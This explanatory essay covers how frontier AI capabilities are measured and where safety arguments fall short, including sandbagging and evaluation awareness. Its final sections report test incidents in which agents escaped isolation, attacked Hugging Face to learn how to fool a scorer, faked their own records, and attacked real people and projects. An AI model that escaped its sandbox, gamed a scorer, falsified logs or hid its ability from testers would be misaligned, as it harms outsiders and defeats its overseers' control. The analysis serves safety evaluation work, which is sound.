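The best-known measure of autonomy is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can check.
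2. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2).
3. It runs the model six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time, and looks for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve gives the chance of success at each task length, on a logarithmic scale where going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four.
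5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 and *p* is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. These two horizons put *k* at about 0.81, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. For example, a model with GPT-5's 50% horizon but twice its *k* would have an 80% horizon of 59 minutes.

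Which figure matters depends on the threat model. Someone who can check the result and try again may accept a 50% success rate, but a model trying to evade shutdown for weeks would have to get nearly every step right. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of only about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

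A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so repeated attempts would have helped only with the rest.

### Running out of long tasks

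Most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time that same month, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member. The staff member no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

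Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its fitted success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon plot in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The plot had shown horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 64 hours in eight months.

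Longer tasks are expensive to make. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. METR already relied on estimates of human completion times for most of the long tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, the task set it introduced in January 2026, and had measured times for only 5 of the 31.

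The shortage weakens a common safety argument. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its near successors posed low risk partly by extrapolating the time horizon aggressively over the next six months, though it conceded that it could not rule out a break in the trend. The argument works only if testers can measure the horizon and it is still well below a dangerous level.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The doubling time may stay steady even when the rate at which models improve has changed.

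### Tidy tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises the more basic objection that the tasks are unrealistic. Real projects have vague goals, involve other people and rarely come with a program that marks the result. METR largely agrees. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It has also found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, since code can pass every automatic test and still be too untidy for a colleague to maintain.

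METR's human baselines come from contractors who are new to each task, though they have about five years of relevant experience on average and most attended leading universities. If an employee who knew the project could do a two-hour task in 30 minutes, a two-hour horizon would mean only 30 minutes of that employee's work. This affects the estimated horizon more than its growth rate, since dividing every time by four leaves the doubling time unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if familiarity saved proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, which seems quite possible. Counting only successful attempts may have the opposite effect and make the baseline times too short, because the people who would have needed longest may have given up.

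OpenAI has started to measure agents on its own researchers' work, which avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of computing for agents in a day.

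The doubling since March is good evidence of progress on messy work, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The figures understate the progress if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suited the agents.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate autonomy. He converted models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes, by his figures) and 41 times as long as Google's.

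Part of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done. METR knows that a task is possible once a person has completed it, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot work. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%. Still, impossible requests alone can't easily explain a 33-fold gap, and other evidence also suggests that models fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

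### Choosing the next experiment

AI researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill known as research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the experimental part of that skill separately from programming. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8) runs it and reports the results, and the model then plans the next one. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each attempt may use one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, for 40 hours within a 120-hour limit.

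Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same coding agent and limits, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

The main score, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

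The models' final results have improved much more slowly. Progress measured by the quality of the final solution, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months and did not speed up. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at matching an expert's result, but the amount by which they surpass it has not grown similarly. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a developer could buy 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by an expert.

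Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found no newly invented components. The experts' submissions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined existing methods, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% modified something. Tasks that fit on one chip may leave little room for invention, so this result is weak evidence about whether models can invent as well as people.

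The tasks are simplified in one important way, because the model can see how well each attempt scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring visible, so nobody knows how much hiding it would have lowered their performance.

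Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reported. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models had to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Human agreement was estimated at 77%, and guessing would give 50%.

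### From research skill to the pace of progress

Anthropic and OpenAI define their AI research thresholds by how fast research goes or how much of their staff's work a model can do, neither of which a benchmark measures. TasteVal defines doubling a researcher's taste as equivalent to doubling the computing power for experiments. If a company's progress depended only on experiments like TasteVal's, replacing its experts with Opus 5.5 would more than double the pace, enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. But companies run much larger experiments, many at a time, and someone also has to choose which problems are worth solving.

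When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, the estimated chance that improvements in research taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as on their small tasks.

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The two findings are compatible because AI can double the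 pace of research long before it can replace every researcher.

People disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, based on her reading of the assessment, while Naam describes the company as saying it will soon. The interval includes values well below 2. METR also attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounted for 60% of the added speed, for example, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level, so the answer may depend on whether the threshold includes acceleration from other causes.

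Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers. The public evidence relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores. Mowshowitz notes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

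OpenAI published more detail, but it too was measuring itself. A company has mixed incentives here, because a high figure impresses investors but also brings the company closer to a threshold that requires costly precautions.

Randomised trials on a fixed task offer a check that doesn't depend on a developer's records. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

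## Can a test show that a model is not dangerous?

A test can show that a model probably lacks a dangerous ability, but only if a model with the ability would probably have passed. One success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, as long as it didn't cheat or recall a published answer. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that has the ability may have refused, run out of tokens, been unlucky or deliberately underperformed. The task may also have been broken, as when AISI misconfigured a cyber test so that no model could solve it.

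Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the test has high sensitivity, which is the chance that a model with the ability would pass. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and that a model without it would always fail. If the model fails a test with 90% sensitivity, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 9% (0.05 / 0.55). If the sensitivity is 30%, the chance falls only to about 41% (0.35 / 0.85). Testers rarely know how sensitive their tests are, but they can get some idea by trying them on a model known to have the ability.

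### The argument from incapability

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. If a harm requires an ability the model lacks, the harm can't happen through that model, whatever the model or its users do. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on guessing at intentions or trusting safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* examines whether models are capable of scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. The paper tests for two abilities that a schemer would presumably need: working out and using facts about its own situation, and reasoning about how to get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully once in use.

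Arguments of this kind need at least five premises:

1. The harm really does require the ability. An attacker may find a route that the threat model left out.
2. A model with the ability would pass the test. It might not if the test measures the wrong skill or contains errors.
3. The testers saw the model's best performance. They may have elicited it poorly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose.
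4. The model failed often enough, and by a wide enough margin, that luck is an unlikely explanation.
5. The model that people go on to use is no more capable than the one tested, including any tools and training they add.

Statistics can help only with the fourth.

### What ten failures prove

If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

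(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten attempts, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so the limit is about 26%. A model with a higher true rate would fail all ten attempts less than 5% of the time. This doesn't make it 95% likely that the true rate is below 26%, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures on AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Kimi K3 completed the same test once in ten attempts. If its true rate was 10%, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten. Testers can learn more from partial progress. Opus 4.6 completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps, which is better evidence than the ten failures alone that it was far from finishing.

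More attempts lower the limit. It is 9.5% after 30 failures in a row, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000 (for large *n*, it is close to 3/*n*). Whether that is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. To be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of succeeding even once, testers need to see about 28 times as many failures as the attacker will make attempts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4). That is 285 failures for an attacker who tries ten times and about 28,000 for one who tries a thousand times. At the $10 a run that AISI paid on average for its larger token budgets, 28,000 runs would cost about $280,000 for a single task.

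Extra attempts can't correct a flaw that affects every attempt. If the released gpt-oss had refused a set of biology questions a thousand times, the upper limit on how often it answers them would have been 0.3%, yet its retrained version beat the expert baseline on the same questions. The limit applies only to the model tested, with the tools, token budget and kind of task used in the test.

The choice of tasks also matters. One attempt at each of ten tasks shows more of the model's range than ten attempts at one task, but then the limit applies to its average success rate on tasks like those. If real attacks are different, the limit doesn't apply to them.

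### Tests that no longer give an upper bound

Like SecureBio's virology test, METR's software tasks can no longer rule out much in the strongest models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish the bound because it did not have enough hard tasks ready to use.

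METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task. The results also fit the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence that supported the same conclusion. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but it is weaker than a test that the model clearly failed. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

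Evaluators also draw conclusions from things that have not happened. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

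The lack of such reports is quite good evidence about research automation, since many people want to automate research and would probably announce it if they succeeded. It would be much poorer evidence about cybercrime, because criminals have good reason to keep quiet. This kind of evidence also comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

### Changes after the test

A finding that a model can't do something can quickly go out of date, as it did when a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial range. Users can also make a finding outdated after release by giving the model new tools or training it further. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* acknowledges, as one limitation of its argument, that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

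Reviews also take time. That report covered models up to mid-July, and METR published its reviews of it in October and November, when Anthropic already had newer models. METR (2026) now considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing each model at release. Regular assessments can cover models a company uses only internally, and they give evaluators a reason to revisit old conclusions. But a model can still change a lot between assessments.

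### Sandbagging

A model might sandbag because someone trained it to, or because it infers that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining. Ordinary elicitation methods assume that the model is trying, so sandbagging can defeat an otherwise well-designed test.

Testers look for deliberate underperformance in several ways. They can read the reasoning a model writes as it works, examine its internal activity, or check for odd patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones on the same subject. They can also train the model on the task and see whether its score rises more than the training should explain. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that tested ten detection methods. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in a separate part of its biology and chemistry assessment.

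For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. METR's conclusion therefore depended partly on OpenAI's answers being true and partly on the model writing out its reasoning.

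A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected. One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could also decide to underperform without leaving a written trace. This doesn't show that any model has done so, but finding no sign of it in a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it was for GPT-5.

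### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, has become very common. In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In one of those tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

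A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour, and in 43% of the transcripts it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

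The complaint is fair, because how often awareness changes the model's conduct matters more than how often the model is aware. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 behavioural tests and sees no misconduct. Taken at face value, that result puts the upper limit on the rate of misconduct at 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, and always behaved well when it did, only the other 40 runs show how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking. No misconduct in 40 runs gives an upper limit of 7.2%. If awareness affected its conduct in only 43% of the runs, 570 would remain and the limit would be 0.5%.

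Testers can estimate the effect by changing what they tell a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong writer called peralice put Anthropic's Fable models in a honeypot, an artificial setting that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line to tell the models that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a real programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its good record in honeypots may not carry over to ordinary work. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it measures the effect that cheema found missing from Anthropic's report.

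Evaluation awareness most directly undermines tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies, cheats or tries to escape its restrictions. A model can pass these tests by behaving well when it detects signs of a test. Tests of a model's own refusals may have the same weakness, but tests of filters that run separately from the model do not.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the target was real. Awareness undermines these tests mainly when it leads to sandbagging, which also requires the model to have some reason to hide its ability. Most of the cyber and biology findings of 2026 are high scores, which awareness gives no reason to doubt.

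A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also behave worse, doing things that it would not do to real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this explained why Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a cyber test. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. Testers can therefore learn more from a bad result than from a good one, as they can when testing ability.

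Good results can be disputed for the same reason. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict the same good results, so more tests of the same kind would not show which is right, but experiments like peralice's might.

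### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews show how much the case for safety still depends on what a model cannot do. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities.

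A year later the models were far stronger, but METR's reasoning was similar. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

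METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR's agreement is not an independent measurement of the risk. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR had much more internal data for its November review of the report's section on automated research, and it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, there is little margin left for arguing that models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities, at least in AI research.

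### From incapability to safeguards

Once a developer can no longer say that a model is unable to cause a harm, it has to argue that the model won't try to, or that safeguards will stop the harm if the model or a user tries. OpenAI was already in this position when it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cyberattack.

Anthropic's August report combines all three arguments in eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report then argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If there were such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is therefore least confident in its safeguards when the behavioural tests have failed, and evaluation awareness undermines those tests.

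There are other reasons it is hard to show that a model won't try to cause harm. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on them.

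The argument that a model is safe therefore has to rest mostly on safeguards. Anyone making this argument has to assume that the model may be both capable and badly behaved, and show that the harm would still not happen. For misuse, this means showing that filters and account checks hold up against skilled attackers. For a misaligned model, it means showing that the model can't get out of its restricted environment, and that monitors would catch a harmful action in time for someone to stop it.

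Tests of safeguards produce negative results as well. If ten independent attacks on a filter all fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 26%. Layering safeguards helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still miss 10% if the same attacks defeat both. Safeguards do have one practical advantage over incapability, because a developer can keep testing them after release, watch for breaches and repair what fails.

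Developers of open-weight models can't rely on this argument because users can remove the safeguards. If such a model is capable of serious harm, its developer can argue that equally dangerous models are already available, as OpenAI partly did for gpt-oss, or keep the weights private.

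## What happens when a test harms outsiders?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models had also targeted outsiders during their own cyber tests. In all three cases, the testers had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

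### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. OpenAI (2026) said both models were less likely to refuse requests and ran without the filters that block attacks in its public products. Each copy of a model was supposed to work alone and offline.

On 8 July the agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's research systems. Two days later, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used stolen credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its data-processing servers and download four private code repositories.

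Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its research systems. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, more than a week after the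 break-in. OpenAI might have taken longer to notice if the agents had not also attacked its own systems.

The agents obtained some internal data and credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent only simulated its destructive commands to cloud services. The damage was therefore much smaller than the agents' access would have allowed.

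OpenAI first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions. An outside investigation by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research corrected this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

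Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

### What the August reports left open

The reports do not fully explain why OpenAI let the tests continue after several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, another alert led staff to discover that ExploitGym agents were misusing an internal service, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The service crashed in early July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to the early signals, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

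METR and Redwood did not examine OpenAI's response. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also did not check OpenAI's report, although OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings.

The evidence has weaknesses too. METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The model was one of those involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Agents had also practised falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious, but successful tampering might leave no trace.

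OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained and used the research model. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt given to the agents. METR says the agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw in each task, so they had at least some warning that other methods were not allowed.

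### The incidents at AISI and Anthropic

AISI's incident came from a test that it ran 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. The *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online.

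In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched old records and found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they occurred in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. In each incident, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

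In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In a fifth, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

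Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in records its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to think they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In its later assessment, Anthropic describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

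### Escapes and open connections

| Tester | Was the model meant to have internet access? | How it reached outsiders | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | It broke through the isolation | Stronger isolation, or stopping the tests after the earlier warnings |
| Anthropic | No | The connection was open by mistake | Checking the connection before the test |
| AISI | Yes | It used the access AISI had given it | Limits on what it could reach, and live monitoring |

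Only OpenAI's case was a true escape. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports other escapes that did not involve attacks on outside companies. OpenAI's research model had left its test environment on earlier occasions, and Anthropic's Mythos had once gained internet access it was not supposed to have and emailed a researcher.

The difference matters most for prevention. Testers can find an open connection with a routine check, but not a flaw that nobody knows about. To guard against escapes, they need several independent barriers and someone watching in case all of them fail.

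Models attacked people and companies that nobody had authorised them to attack, so it matters less for judging the models whether the connection was closed, open by mistake or open on purpose.

### Why realistic tests are risky

The features that make a worst-case test informative also make an accident more harmful. The test requires a capable model, but a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser may also find flaws in the software that contains it.

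Reducing a model's refusals has a similar drawback. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold, but that setup restores safeguards that a worst-case test has to leave out.

Lifelike targets make it harder for a model to tell a simulation from a real company. Anthropic notes that cyber ranges commonly include realistic details, so looking real is not clear evidence that a target is real. Internet access makes a test more realistic, since human attackers have it, but it also lets the model reach real targets.

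Hard tasks and large computing budgets increase the risk. Testers now need very hard tasks, and some turn out to be impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the Hugging Face attack came mainly from agents using very large amounts of reasoning, which gave them more time to look for ways to cheat.

Even rare accidents become likely over enough runs. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to accidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the 28,000 runs needed to test against an attacker with a thousand attempts would produce about one accident. The rate depends heavily on the set-up, since four of the six accidents came from the same faulty test.

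Some precautions make a test only slightly less realistic. A monitor that steps in only when a model goes beyond the agreed targets should barely affect the model's score on the intended task. Cutting off internet access reduces realism more, because some real attacks depend on it.

### What testers changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model. It now runs high-risk code from models inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls. It also requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning in every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

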